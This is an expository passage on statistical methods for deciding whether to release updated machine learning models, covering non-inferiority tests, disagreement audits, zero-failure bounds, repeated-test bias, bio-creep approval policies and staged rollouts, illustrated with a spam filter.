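$$H_0: D \le -\varepsilon \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: D > -\varepsilon$$

In the spam filter example, the measured gain is 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.35. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors leaves −0.17. If the administrator had chosen a tolerance of half a point, the candidate would pass, because the data are good enough to rule out a decline that large. McNemar's test could not show that the candidate was any better, because there were too few data to confirm such a small improvement.

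Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, recommend basing the tolerance on what matters in the application. The team has to set it before seeing the results. On a server that handles 100,000 messages a month, a tolerance of half a percentage point allows 500 extra errors a month. A possible decline can still be acceptable if the candidate is cheaper to run or the incumbent is about to become outdated. Some teams instead require the candidate to be better than the incumbent. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) simulates a rule that it must be at least two points better. In that simulation, a method designed for checking results as they come in needed, on average, 63% as many test examples as a test of fixed size.

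All these calculations assume independent test cases, but real cases often come in clusters, such as several scans of one patient. Treating related cases as independent makes the result look more certain than it is, so Hong and colleagues' method estimates the variation between whole clusters. Suppose the 2,000 test messages came from 200 mailing campaigns of ten messages each, and the differences between the two versions had a correlation of 0.3 within a campaign. The variance would be $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as large, which would lower the lower limit from −0.17 to −0.70 points, and the candidate would fail the half-point test.

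### Requiring every slice to pass

To protect individual slices, Zhang and colleagues apply the non-inferiority test to each one separately. They release the candidate only if it passes on every slice, and otherwise keep the incumbent.

A candidate must pass the test for every slice to be released, so each test doesn't need the stronger evidence that statisticians normally demand when they run many tests and one may succeed by luck. If a candidate is unacceptably worse on one slice, it will pass that slice's test at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can only create more chances to reject it.

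Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that was worse by 0.022 on one slice, against a tolerance of 0.02, and better by 0.08 on all the others. Each slice had 512 test examples. The table gives the percentage of 20,000 trials in which each rule released this harmful candidate.

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good point estimate | 41.2 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| No detected harm | 92.7 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
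| Non-inferiority | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The second rule gets worse with more slices because it divides its 5% allowance for false alarms among them, so each slice needs stronger evidence of harm. The harm was barely over the limit, and a larger decline would have been easier to detect. But all three rules used the same data, and only the non-inferiority rule kept harmful releases below 5%.

This protection also blocks some safe candidates. When the candidate was slightly better on every slice, the non-inferiority rule released it in 96% of trials with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32, because it had to pass on every slice and chance could make it fail on any of them. With 2,048 examples per slice, it passed almost every time.

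Searching among candidates does require a correction. In another simulation, every candidate in the library was slightly too harmful to release, and any that passed its own 5% test could go live. With 100 candidates, a harmful candidate was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. The candidates' results were independent in this simulation, so 100 similar versions from one training run would probably inflate the risk less. A team can avoid the problem by searching as much as it likes on development data, choosing one candidate, and testing only that one on fresh data.

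When Zhang and colleagues tried the procedure on real networks that classify handwritten digits, it kept the incumbent in all ten runs. In five of those runs, continued training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, though the candidates they submitted blended the old and new weights and improved slightly less. Each digit was a slice with a tolerance of three points and only 35 to 37 test images. With 36 images, the method subtracts 41 points from the measured change, so a candidate would have had to improve by about 38 points on a digit that the incumbent usually got right more than 90% of the time. Reducing the subtraction to below three points would take about 6,658 images per digit.

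Those numbers are so high partly because the method, a general inequality for bounded scores, does not account for how often the two versions agree. It would subtract the same 41 points even if the candidate matched the incumbent on every image.

### The disagreement bound

Agreement is informative because it limits how much accuracy can change. The change in the error rate is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, and both kinds of flip count towards churn, the disagreement rate, written here as $\rho$:

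$$|\text{error}_{\text{new}} - \text{error}_{\text{old}}| = |\text{NFR} - \text{PFR}| \le \text{NFR} + \text{PFR} \le \rho$$

If the candidate filter and the current one disagree on 0.4% of mail, the candidate's error rate can be at most 0.4 percentage points higher, whichever filter is right. Calculating this limit requires no labels. More generally, if a wrong decision causes a loss of at most $B$ and the filters disagree on a fraction $\rho$ of mail, the average loss can change by at most $B\rho$.

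Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a two-stage audit on this bound. The team first sets a tolerance, such as one point, and an overall error allowance, such as 5%, which it divides between the stages. The audit then runs as follows:

1. Both versions process the same live, unlabelled inputs, while the incumbent continues to make the real decisions.
2. After each input, a program updates an upper limit on the disagreement rate. The limit is slightly wider than an ordinary one, so that it stays valid however often the team looks at it.
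3. If $B$ times this limit falls below the tolerance, the candidate passes without any labels.
4. If the disagreement rate is too high for that, the second stage sends some of the disagreements to a person for labelling. Input $t$ has a probability $\pi_t$ of selection, which may depend on the input itself and on past results.
5. The program estimates the change in error from the labelled disagreements and keeps an interval around the estimate. The candidate passes when the whole interval lies below the tolerance, and the audit raises an alarm when the whole interval lies above zero.

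Since only some disagreements get a label, each labelled one has to stand in for others. Input $t$ contributes

$$Z_t = \frac{A_t L_t}{\pi_t}\, D_t$$

to the average, where $A_t$ is 1 if the versions disagree, $L_t$ is 1 if a person labels the input, and $D_t$ is 1 for a new error and −1 for a corrected one. If a disagreement had a one in four chance of selection, it counts four times. The average of $Z_t$ is then correct in expectation, even if a poor judge model chose the selection probabilities. A bad judge only wastes labels.

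Balachandran replayed over 14,000 streams of data from 785 pairs of real models. With a one-point tolerance, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates finished with no labels. The audits of updates that disagreed on more than 1% of inputs needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for the same statistical method applied to randomly chosen inputs. In the main experiment, the interval missed the true change at some point in 1 of 4,290 streams. The audit detected 651 of 660 updates that had raised the error rate by two points or more, and it raised no false alarm in 2,406 opportunities.

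The 56% figure depends on the kinds of update in the collection. Most pairs differed only in a final layer trained on fixed features, and the typical harmless update changed at most 0.05% of decisions. Even the small updates that Watson-Daniels and colleagues simulated had more churn than that. Many of those updates would therefore need labels, as would all of Prastalo and Jablonka's chemistry networks. Balachandran's own fine-tuned language models disagreed on up to 31% of inputs. The audit remained reliable for them, though detection rates were slightly lower, at about 92%.

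The guarantee has three main conditions. First, the inputs must be independent draws from a source that does not change. In simulations with a changing source, the interval missed the moving average in 6% to 16% of streams, but restarting it every 2,000 inputs mostly fixed this. Second, the loss from an error must depend only on the final decision. If another program uses the filter's scores directly, two versions can agree on every decision and still affect that program differently. For losses that change smoothly with the score, a variant of the bound uses the average difference in scores. Third, the choice of what to label must not depend on the right answer. An administrator who labels the disagreements that users complained about would find many new errors and few corrected ones, because users rarely complain when the filter starts catching spam it used to miss.

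Labelling only the cases where two versions disagree is an older idea. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, applied it to a network that checks recordings from implanted heart monitors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Experts labelled only the 307 of 4,302 recordings on which the old and new versions disagreed. The resulting estimates were that the new version correctly rejected 87.5% of the recordings without the condition, and the old one 72.7%.

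Musgrove and colleagues then had experts label all 1,372 recordings in a second dataset, from different patients. The new version scored 88.9%, close to the estimate, but the old version scored 81.4%, so the improvement was 7.5 points instead of 14.8. Disagreements between the versions show how many errors an update adds and removes. Calculating a rejection rate from those counts also requires the old version's rate and the share of patients with the condition, both of which came from earlier data. The audit avoids these assumptions because it estimates only the overall change in error.

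### What zero failures prove

Some failures are so harmful that a team wants to see none at all. Suppose a candidate fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent test cases are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

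If a candidate has no failures in 3,000 test cases, its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The bound is 3 divided by the number of cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication. After 100 operations without one, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The rule also gives a rough idea of how much unlabelled traffic the first stage of a disagreement audit needs. If two versions agree on 300 inputs in a row, their disagreement rate is probably below 1%.

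A bound of 1 in 1,000 is weak for a busy system. On a server with 100,000 messages a month, it allows up to 100 failures a month. A single failure among the 3,000 cases would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning no failures, should change someone's estimate of a language model's failure rate. In one example, the benchmark has 520 harmful prompts, and the model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or half that. A clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and half that, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. A benchmark that is adequate for detecting common failures can therefore be nearly useless for detecting rare ones.

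Running more random tests is an inefficient way to improve this. Kaur shows that a targeted attack is far more efficient if it usually succeeds against bad models and usually fails against good ones. If it succeeds 90% of the time against bad models and 10% of the time against good ones, one failed attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the rarer case. These rates are invented, and a team would need known good and bad models to estimate its own. The search for disagreements between two versions could serve as such an attack, but its results would not provide a failure rate, because it does not draw inputs at random from real traffic.

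The bound applies to a failure that somebody can define, but a candidate may also fail in ways that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next input causes a type of failure not yet seen in testing. It builds on an old problem in ecology, estimating the probability that the next animal belongs to a new species. The standard estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. Similarly, if 5,000 test messages reveal twelve types of failure and four of these occur only once, the estimated chance that the next message causes a new type is 4 in 5,000.

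Li and colleagues use a different method. They record whether each test input causes a new type of failure and calculate an upper limit from that record. The limit stays valid while testing continues, so a team can stop as soon as it is low enough. They assume that test inputs resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. The method suits a fixed system, whose known failures the team can handle with separate rules. If the team retrains the classifier to remove a failure, the result is a new candidate, and the earlier test results no longer apply.

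### Complete reversal on half a per cent of traffic

Suppose scanned contracts make up 0.5% of a company's mail. The incumbent delivers all of them but the candidate quarantines them, and the two versions agree on everything else. The candidate's error rate is half a percentage point higher, so a certificate that it is within a one-point tolerance is correct. Yet on a server that handles 100,000 messages a month, the candidate would quarantine 500 contracts in that time.

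The disagreement audit would probably approve this candidate in its first stage, before anyone read any messages, because the disagreement rate is only 0.5%. McNemar's test might catch the problem. A test set of 2,000 messages would contain about ten contracts, and ten negative flips with no positive ones would be highly significant. But if the candidate also corrected ten errors elsewhere, the test would show no difference. Reading a few dozen of the disagreements would reveal the pattern in either case, and is quick enough to do even when the certificate does not require it.

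Slices solve the problem if somebody has made contracts a slice. To limit the possible decline on contracts to one percentage point, the administrator would need about 300 contracts on which both versions agree. A random sample would need 60,000 messages to include that many, so it is better to collect contracts deliberately. Even then, a one-point tolerance would allow the new version to reverse every decision on 1% of contracts, perhaps all those from one law firm. Finer slices reduce this risk but need more data, and Zhang and colleagues point out that their guarantee does not cover slices that nobody listed.

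Harm-weighted losses count some errors more than others. If losing a contract is 50 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the candidate raises the average loss by $0.005 \times 50 = 0.25$, far above a tolerance of 0.01. The price is a weaker disagreement bound. With $B = 50$, the candidate passes without labels only if the versions disagree on less than 0.02% of all mail, which takes about 15,000 messages without a single disagreement. If a program can recognise contracts reliably, the administrator can apply the bound to each kind of mail separately:

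$$|\text{change in average loss}| \le \sum_k B_k\,\rho_k$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the share of all mail that is of kind $k$ and on which the versions disagree, and $B_k$ is the largest penalty for an error on that kind. Disagreements about newsletters then count once, and only those about contracts count 50 times.

Choosing the weights is difficult because the harm from an error also depends on what happens next. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore separates how often a system fails from how likely a failure is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. For example, if staff checked the quarantine every hour, most lost contracts would be harmless, but the ones they missed might be the costly ones.

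Slices and weights help little with distant inputs. If messages like the one with enormous attachments arrive once in a million, errors on them would add at most 0.01 to the average loss, even if each error were 10,000 times as bad as usual. A random sample of 3,000 messages would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The administrator therefore has to create or collect such messages and decide in advance which answers are acceptable. A candidate that fails on them may deserve rejection even if it passes every test on ordinary traffic.

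## Errors that build up over repeated tests and updates

A test on fresh data fairly judges one frozen candidate, but a team that retrains every month usually tries many candidates on the data it has and releases successive updates. Trying many candidates makes the chosen one look better than it is. The classifier can also get steadily worse over many updates, even if every test result is correct.

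### Why the best of many candidates looks too good

Suppose the administrator of the spam filter trains 20 candidates with different settings and tests them all on the same 2,000 labelled messages. Each candidate's measured gain has a standard error of 0.35 points, as in the earlier example. Even if every candidate is exactly as accurate as the incumbent, some will look better by chance, and the administrator will pick the one with the largest measured gain.

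| Candidates tried | Average apparent gain of the best one | Chance that it passes a 5% test for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 points | 5% |
| 5 | 0.41 points | 23% |
| 20 | 0.65 points | 64% |
| 100 | 0.88 points | 99% |

These figures assume that the candidates' results are independent, but real results are correlated because every candidate is compared with the same incumbent on the same messages. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 would still look 0.46 points better on average by luck alone.

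In general, if $\hat D_c$ is the measured gain of candidate $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_c \hat D_c\Big] \;\ge\; \max_c\, \mathbb{E}\big[\hat D_c\big]$$

The left side is the average score of the winner, and the right side is the true gain of the best candidate. Picking the candidate with the highest score is still sensible, as long as nobody treats that score as the winner's true gain.

### BRIDGE

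Testing the winner on fresh messages avoids this bias but leaves fewer messages for choosing it. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) proposes a rule that makes fuller use of the same labels through cross-fitting. In its standard form, the rule has 173 candidates, which change the incumbent's threshold or mix its scores with those of other models. It splits 1,800 labelled examples into three parts, picks the best candidate on two of them, and compares that candidate with the incumbent on the third. It repeats the last two steps until each part has been used once for the comparison.

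The rule then pools the three comparisons and resamples them 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain in weighted F1 (an average of the classes' F1 scores) varies by chance. It accepts an update only if the gain exceeds half a point in at least 95% of the resamples. After accepting an update, it repeats the selection using all 1,800 examples and releases the winner, which may differ from the candidates it compared.

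Sunaryono tested the rule on 76 real datasets and clinical tasks and 1,400 synthetic ones, and checked every accepted update on separate data. Under the usual practice of accepting any measured gain, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates, depending on the collection of datasets, brought no improvement on the separate data. With BRIDGE, the figure was at most 1.7%. Of the updates that seemed to gain half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that seemed to gain more than two points.

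Sunaryono also switched each safeguard on and off. The table shows the percentage of accepted updates that were false improvements, for two groups of datasets not used to design the rule.

| Safeguards | First 11 datasets | Second 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 27.7 |
| Margin only | 10.2 | 16.7 |
| Cross-fitting only | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| Lower bound only | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| Lower bound and margin | 2.7 | 3.4 |
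| All three | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The lower bound helped most, which Sunaryono had not predicted. In the first group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Cross-fitting seems to matter more when the search covers many candidates. With 11,249 candidates, false improvements in the second group reached 9.2% without cross-fitting and 3.4% with it.

BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. Per 100 decisions in the first group, accepting every measured gain released 59.5 updates that really gained more than half a point, while BRIDGE released 24.9. Across all the collections, BRIDGE kept 34% to 80% of such updates. Choosing a candidate on two-thirds of the data and judging it on the rest was about as safe but released only 13.4. A corrected t-test, with a new candidate chosen in each of ten splits, released 29.8, with 2.3% false improvements. A team that minds missing improvements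 more than releasing a few useless updates might prefer it.

An update can also be a real improvement by the chosen measure and still greatly change the classifier's behaviour. On the clinical tasks, Sunaryono's measure treated one more correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. None of the 1,199 updates that BRIDGE accepted on these tasks was a false improvement, but on average they raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, partly because the incumbent's threshold had never been set for that measure. A clinic would need to know about the extra work before deploying the update.

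### Using one test set again and again

Candidates that arrive one at a time cause a similar problem if the team tests them all on the same data. Each result tells the developers something about that data, and they use it, knowingly or not, when they build the next candidate. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, a page on the agency's own research, explains why manufacturers are tempted. Good labelled medical data is hard to collect, and a company that has agreed a plan for future updates with the agency may have many of them to test. The agency's researchers repeatedly modified and retrained five types of model and tested them on one fairly small dataset. The measured AUC rose well above the true one. (AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.)

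In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who exploits the test set. The first model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer altered the weights of irrelevant features one at a time and, whenever a change passed the test, pushed the same weight further. The developer proposed 50 changes, all tested on the same 100 cases, and each test allowed a 10% chance of a wrong approval. The tests approved at least one worse model in 75% of the runs. By the end, they indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

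The remedies limit what the developer learns from each test. Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists published one in 2015, called the reusable holdout. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test data. The developer sees only the training score unless the two differ noticeably, in which case the developer sees the test score with random noise added. In the FDA's experiments, Thresholdout reduced the inflation of AUC but made the reported figures less certain. Another method, the Ladder, was designed for machine learning competitions and reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. According to Feng and colleagues, methods with such guarantees need test sets far larger than most medical developers have.

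In Feng and colleagues' approach, the developer learns only whether each candidate passed. There are two possible histories after one test and four after two, so a developer who reacts to every result could propose any of $2^T - 1$ different models over $T$ tests. For 15 tests that is 32,767. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among them would leave each test a very strict 0.0003%. When a candidate passes, Feng and colleagues therefore transfer its test's share of the allowance to later tests. They also ask the developer to write down an update plan in advance, because candidates that stay close to the plan need less correction.

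One simulation used 800 test cases and a developer whose updates were mostly good. Equal division approved two updates on average, passing on the allowance approved 4.5, and adding the written plan approved 5.5. The final AUC was 0.75 with equal division and 0.80 with the plan. In the simulation with the exploitative developer, all of these methods kept the chance of any wrong approval to about 10%.

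Corrections of this kind cannot bring an old test set up to date. The set still contains last year's mail, and it cannot be used to test a candidate classifier that relies on a feature nobody recorded at the time.

### Small losses that all pass

Accuracy can fall a long way even if the administrator collects fresh messages for every test and no test gives a wrong result. If the filter starts at 97% accuracy and each update is allowed to lose half a percentage point, ten updates could bring it down to 92%. On a server with 100,000 messages a month, monthly errors would rise from 3,000 to 8,000, although every update was within the tolerance.

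Larger test sets do not prevent small losses from building up over repeated updates. A candidate that is really a quarter of a point worse has about an 18% chance of passing the non-inferiority test with 2,000 messages and about an 80% chance with 24,500, because a larger sample makes it easier to show that the loss is within the tolerance. Twenty such updates would add up to a loss of five points.

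Statisticians call this bio-creep. The name comes from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly less effective than the one it was compared with. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software because a company can change it quickly and cheaply. In their account, a manufacturer may propose a slightly worse model without bad intentions, because it wants one that is simpler or needs fewer measurements from each patient.

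They judge a model by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it is better on at least one of these and no more than a set tolerance worse on the other. Requiring some improvement is a weak safeguard against creep. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Both are acceptable with a tolerance of five points, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

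### Four approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon compare two simple policies with two that control errors over time. Both simple policies test each candidate at the 5% significance level, one against the original model and the other against the latest approved model.

The third policy, called BAC for "bad approval count", requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. It starts with the oldest and stops at the first failure. The candidate has to pass every comparison, so the policy need not split its error allowance among them. It does ration the allowance over time:

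$$\sum_{\text{tests in the window}} \alpha_t \;\le\; \alpha$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the chance of a wrong approval allowed in a single test. The total budget $\alpha$ limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window, and in the simulations it was 0.2 over 15 periods. Each new test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. The fourth policy, BABR, uses the same comparisons but enlarges the budget whenever a model is found superior to the last model that was itself found superior. A developer who delivers real improvements can then get later updates approved more easily.

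The table gives sensitivity in per cent, and specificity followed much the same pattern. The first two columns of results are for the model in use at the end, and the other two are averages over the whole period.

| Policy | Slow decline, final | Rise and fall, final | Growing training data, average | Large improvements, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
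| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Compare with the latest | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

In the first scenario, the developer kept proposing the alternating trade-offs described above. When each proposal was compared with the latest model, about nine were approved, and sensitivity fell by seven points. In the second scenario, the proposed models improved for 15 periods and then repeatedly declined and recovered. When each proposal was compared with the original model, about 42 were approved, many of them during declines, because even a declining model was better than the original.

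Comparing a candidate only with the original version can miss a large drop from the latest one. Suppose a spam filter has improved from 97% to 99% accuracy and the tolerance is half a point. A candidate at 96.8% would pass a comparison with the original, although it would more than triple the current error rate. A comparison with the latest version would reject that candidate but could allow a run of half-point losses, which a comparison with the original would stop after the first one or two. Comparing with every approved version, as BAC does, prevents a candidate from falling more than one tolerance below the best of them, unless a test gives the wrong result.

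This control delays improvements. In the third scenario, the developer retrained one model on a growing dataset. Every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity, but the two with error budgets took longer to get there. Approving everything did best in that scenario and in the fourth, where every proposal was a large improvement. But it did very badly in the first, and a regulator or manager doesn't know in advance which scenario applies.

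A longer window gives stronger protection but makes approval harder. If the window never closed, the budget would only shrink, and eventually almost no update could pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that an automatic policy cannot control errors forever without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

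### Error budgets for an unlimited number of updates

If every candidate is unacceptable and each has a chance $\eta$ of passing its test anyway, the chance that at least one gets through in $G$ updates is

$$1 - (1-\eta)^G$$

With $\eta$ at 5%, this is 40% after ten updates and 92% after 50. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, keep the total risk below a fixed limit $\delta$ by making each test stricter than the one before. Apart from a small reserve, update number $r$ gets the allowance

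$$\delta_r = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

and these allowances add up to $\delta$ however many updates there are. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first update gets 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. This is less harsh than it looks. Instead of the usual 1.645 standard errors, the non-inferiority test would subtract about 1.9 for the first update, 3.4 for the tenth and 4.5 for the hundredth. To keep the test equally sensitive, the hundredth update would need about six times as many labelled examples as the first.

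Sun and colleagues apply the method to AI analysts, systems that analyse experiments and decide, for example, whether two versions of a drug deliver the active substance equally well. They use it to limit the rate of false positives, with a target of 5%. Each new version must pass a test on newly simulated experiments in which the correct answer is negative. In two case studies, a language model proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. False positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% when the updates were not checked, but stayed at or below 4.5% with the method. The analysts' ability to detect real effects was 82% and 96% of that achieved by a procedure given near-exact error rates.

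A fixed set of simulated experiments was less reliable. In the first case study, it let through a version above the 5% target in four of the 20 runs. In the second, it let none through, because its test cases happened to cover the situations where the bad updates failed. Sun and colleagues also compare every version with the same reference analysis, so that small differences between successive versions cannot accumulate.

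Their guarantee covers only the situations they simulate. In a few other situations, the false positive rate slightly exceeded the target, at up to 5.8%. The shrinking allowance would work just as well for a spam filter, but the administrator cannot simulate next month's spam and would need people to label real messages.

### When the population changes

All these policies use past data to predict how a model will do after its release. Suppose a candidate is better than the incumbent on the shopping offers that arrive in December and worse on everything else. If the administrator tests it in December and releases it in January, it will do worse than the incumbent even though the test result was correct for December.

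Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated candidate models that were worse on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them during their good periods. By the end, sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a model that was never updated. But BAC made almost no bad approvals when the population changed without changing the candidates' ranking. A team can therefore check whether the ranking of its recent versions has been stable from month to month before it relies on such a policy.

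Changes in the data over time also weaken the comparison with the original model. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) examined a model trained in January 2008 to predict the star rating of a Yelp review from its text. The model's average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over the following decade. A candidate that is no worse than such a model may still be quite poor. The original should at least be tested on the same current data as the candidate, since its old test score was measured on a population that no longer exists.

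Feng's method does not commit to one approval policy in advance. It runs several side by side, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives each a weight that depends on its recent results:

$$w_{t,j} \;\propto\; w_{t-1,j}\; e^{-\lambda\, \text{loss}_{t-1,j}}$$

Here $w_{t,j}$ is the weight of policy $j$ in period $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the weights respond to losses. With $\lambda = 1.6$, a typical value in Feng's simulations, after ten periods a policy with an average loss of 0.3 has 4% of the weight of one with an average loss of 0.1. The system can also abstain, for example by passing a case to a doctor, which incurs a fixed loss. If the population never shifts by more than a known amount from one period to the next, the expected average loss stays below that fixed loss plus a margin. The margin was 60% of the fixed loss in the simulations, so the guarantee was fairly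 loose.

In four simulated settings, a version that combined 12 policies matched or beat the best of four fixed policies. Repeated t-tests did well on stable data but badly when the population shifted with each approval, as could happen if doctors changed their behaviour in response to a new model. The case for the more complex method was weaker on real data. On ten years of intensive care records, approving every retrained model gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for both repeated t-tests and Feng's method. On the Yelp reviews, repeated t-tests were slightly ahead. Feng considers approving every model too risky in practice, since nobody could have known beforehand that it would turn out well.

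### Paying for fresh labels

Both the approval policies of Feng, Emerson and Simon and Feng's later method assume a new representative batch of labelled cases in every period. The rise-and-fall simulation used 200 cases in each of 100 periods, a total of 20,000. Some labels arrive very late. Feng, Emerson and Simon describe a blood test for cancer that its developer was evaluating against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. If the developer released an update every month, it could be on its thirtieth update before it had complete results for the first. The test's results would also influence which patients doctors examined, and some correct labels might never become known.

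A team with few labels can update less often. Suppose the administrator can label 2,000 messages a month. Testing one candidate a quarter on 6,000 messages lowers the standard error from 0.35 to 0.20 points, and the filter has only four chances a year, instead of twelve, to lose half a point. But the filter is then up to three months out of date, which may do more harm than the creep it avoids if spam is changing quickly.

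Labelling only disagreements, as in the two-stage audit, also saves work here. The administrator can compare the candidate with both the incumbent and the original by running all three versions on the same mail and labelling each message that any two classify differently. The number of these messages will probably grow over the years, as each update takes the filter further from the original.

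## Staged release and monitoring after an update

A candidate that has passed its tests may still fail on inputs the tests did not include. Teams therefore often release an update in stages, hoping to find such failures while they affect few people. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a typical sequence of stages at the company, whose models make more than 15 million predictions a second at peak times.

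### From shadow run to rollback

In a shadow run, the candidate processes the same live inputs as the incumbent, but only the incumbent's decisions take effect. The team then gives the candidate a small share of real traffic, then larger shares. If something goes wrong, the team rolls back to the incumbent.

| Stage | What the team can observe | Who bears the risk | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
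| Shadow run | Both versions' outputs on the same live inputs | Nobody | How people react to the new outputs |
| Small share | Complaints and corrections from a few users | Those users | Most rare inputs, and harm that appears slowly |
| Wider release | The same from most or all users | Nearly everyone | Errors that nobody notices |
| Rollback | Whether the problem goes away | Users who benefited from the update | Harm already done |

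A shadow run of a spam filter produces no user complaints, because messages that the candidate would have quarantined still reach the inbox. The team can see where the candidate and the current filter disagree, but has to work out which disagreements matter. Complaints start with the limited release, but they are biased. People notice spam in their inbox sooner than they notice a missing message, so a filter that blocks too much may get fewer complaints than one that blocks too little.

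Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing ordinary software, explains how a limited release reduces harm. If a defect makes 20% of requests fail and the new version handles 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. The chapter recommends comparing the new version with the old one while both are running. Comparing this week with last week is riskier, because something other than the update may have changed.

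Uber automatically rolls back an update if error rates, response times or processor use exceed set limits. These limits mostly catch technical failures. A spam filter that quarantines every contract still runs quickly and without crashing, so a team also needs limits on the filter's decisions, such as the share of mail quarantined. A rollback also has to restore everything that belongs with the old weights, including the threshold and any detector of unfamiliar inputs, because otherwise the team deploys an untested combination.

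### What a 1% release can find

Suppose a mail server handles 100,000 messages a month, and the administrator lets the candidate filter a random 1% of them for a month. The candidate mishandles a type of message that makes up one in 100,000. If messages arrive independently, the chance that at least one such message is among the candidate's 1,000 is

$$1 - (1-p)^n = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

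So a month-long release has a 99% chance of missing every message of this type. The table shows how long the administrator would have to wait for a better chance of catching one.

| Messages the candidate handles | Chance of meeting the rare type | Time needed at 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10% | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 63% | 8 years |
| 300,000 | 95% | 25 years |

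For a service that handles 100,000 messages a month, a shadow run on all the mail is a much better way to find rare inputs than a 1% release, because it covers every message and puts no user at risk. If a type of input occurs once in 100,000 messages, a service with 100 million messages a month would almost certainly meet it in a month-long 1% release, which would include ten cases on average.

A staged release also depends on someone noticing errors. If the candidate misfiles one message in 100,000 and users report one in 20 of those errors, it would have to handle about 6 million messages for a 95% chance of at least one report. In a shadow run, the misfiled message would appear in the list of disagreements between the old and new classifiers, but with 100,000 messages a month and 1% churn, that list would have 1,000 entries a month.

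The calculation also changes if the administrator selects users instead of messages. If only one employee receives this type of message, a release to a random 1% of users has a 1% chance of including that employee, however long it lasts. Selecting individual messages avoids this problem, but the same newsletter might then go to the inbox one day and to quarantine the next.

Detecting even common problems can require a fairly large release. Uber estimated that a team needs at least 18,000 users across both versions to rule out, with 90% confidence, a decline of more than 3% in a measure that averages about 0.8.

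### Monitoring without labels

After release, the right answers may arrive late or never. A team can still monitor the alert rate, which is the share of inputs that score above the threshold. It can also compare all the scores. If $F(t)$ is the share of inputs with a score of $t$ or less, the largest gap between the two versions is

$$D = \max_t \big|F_{\text{new}}(t) - F_{\text{old}}(t)\big|$$

The alert rate at threshold $t$ is $1 - F(t)$, so replacing the old version changes it by at most $D$ at any given threshold.

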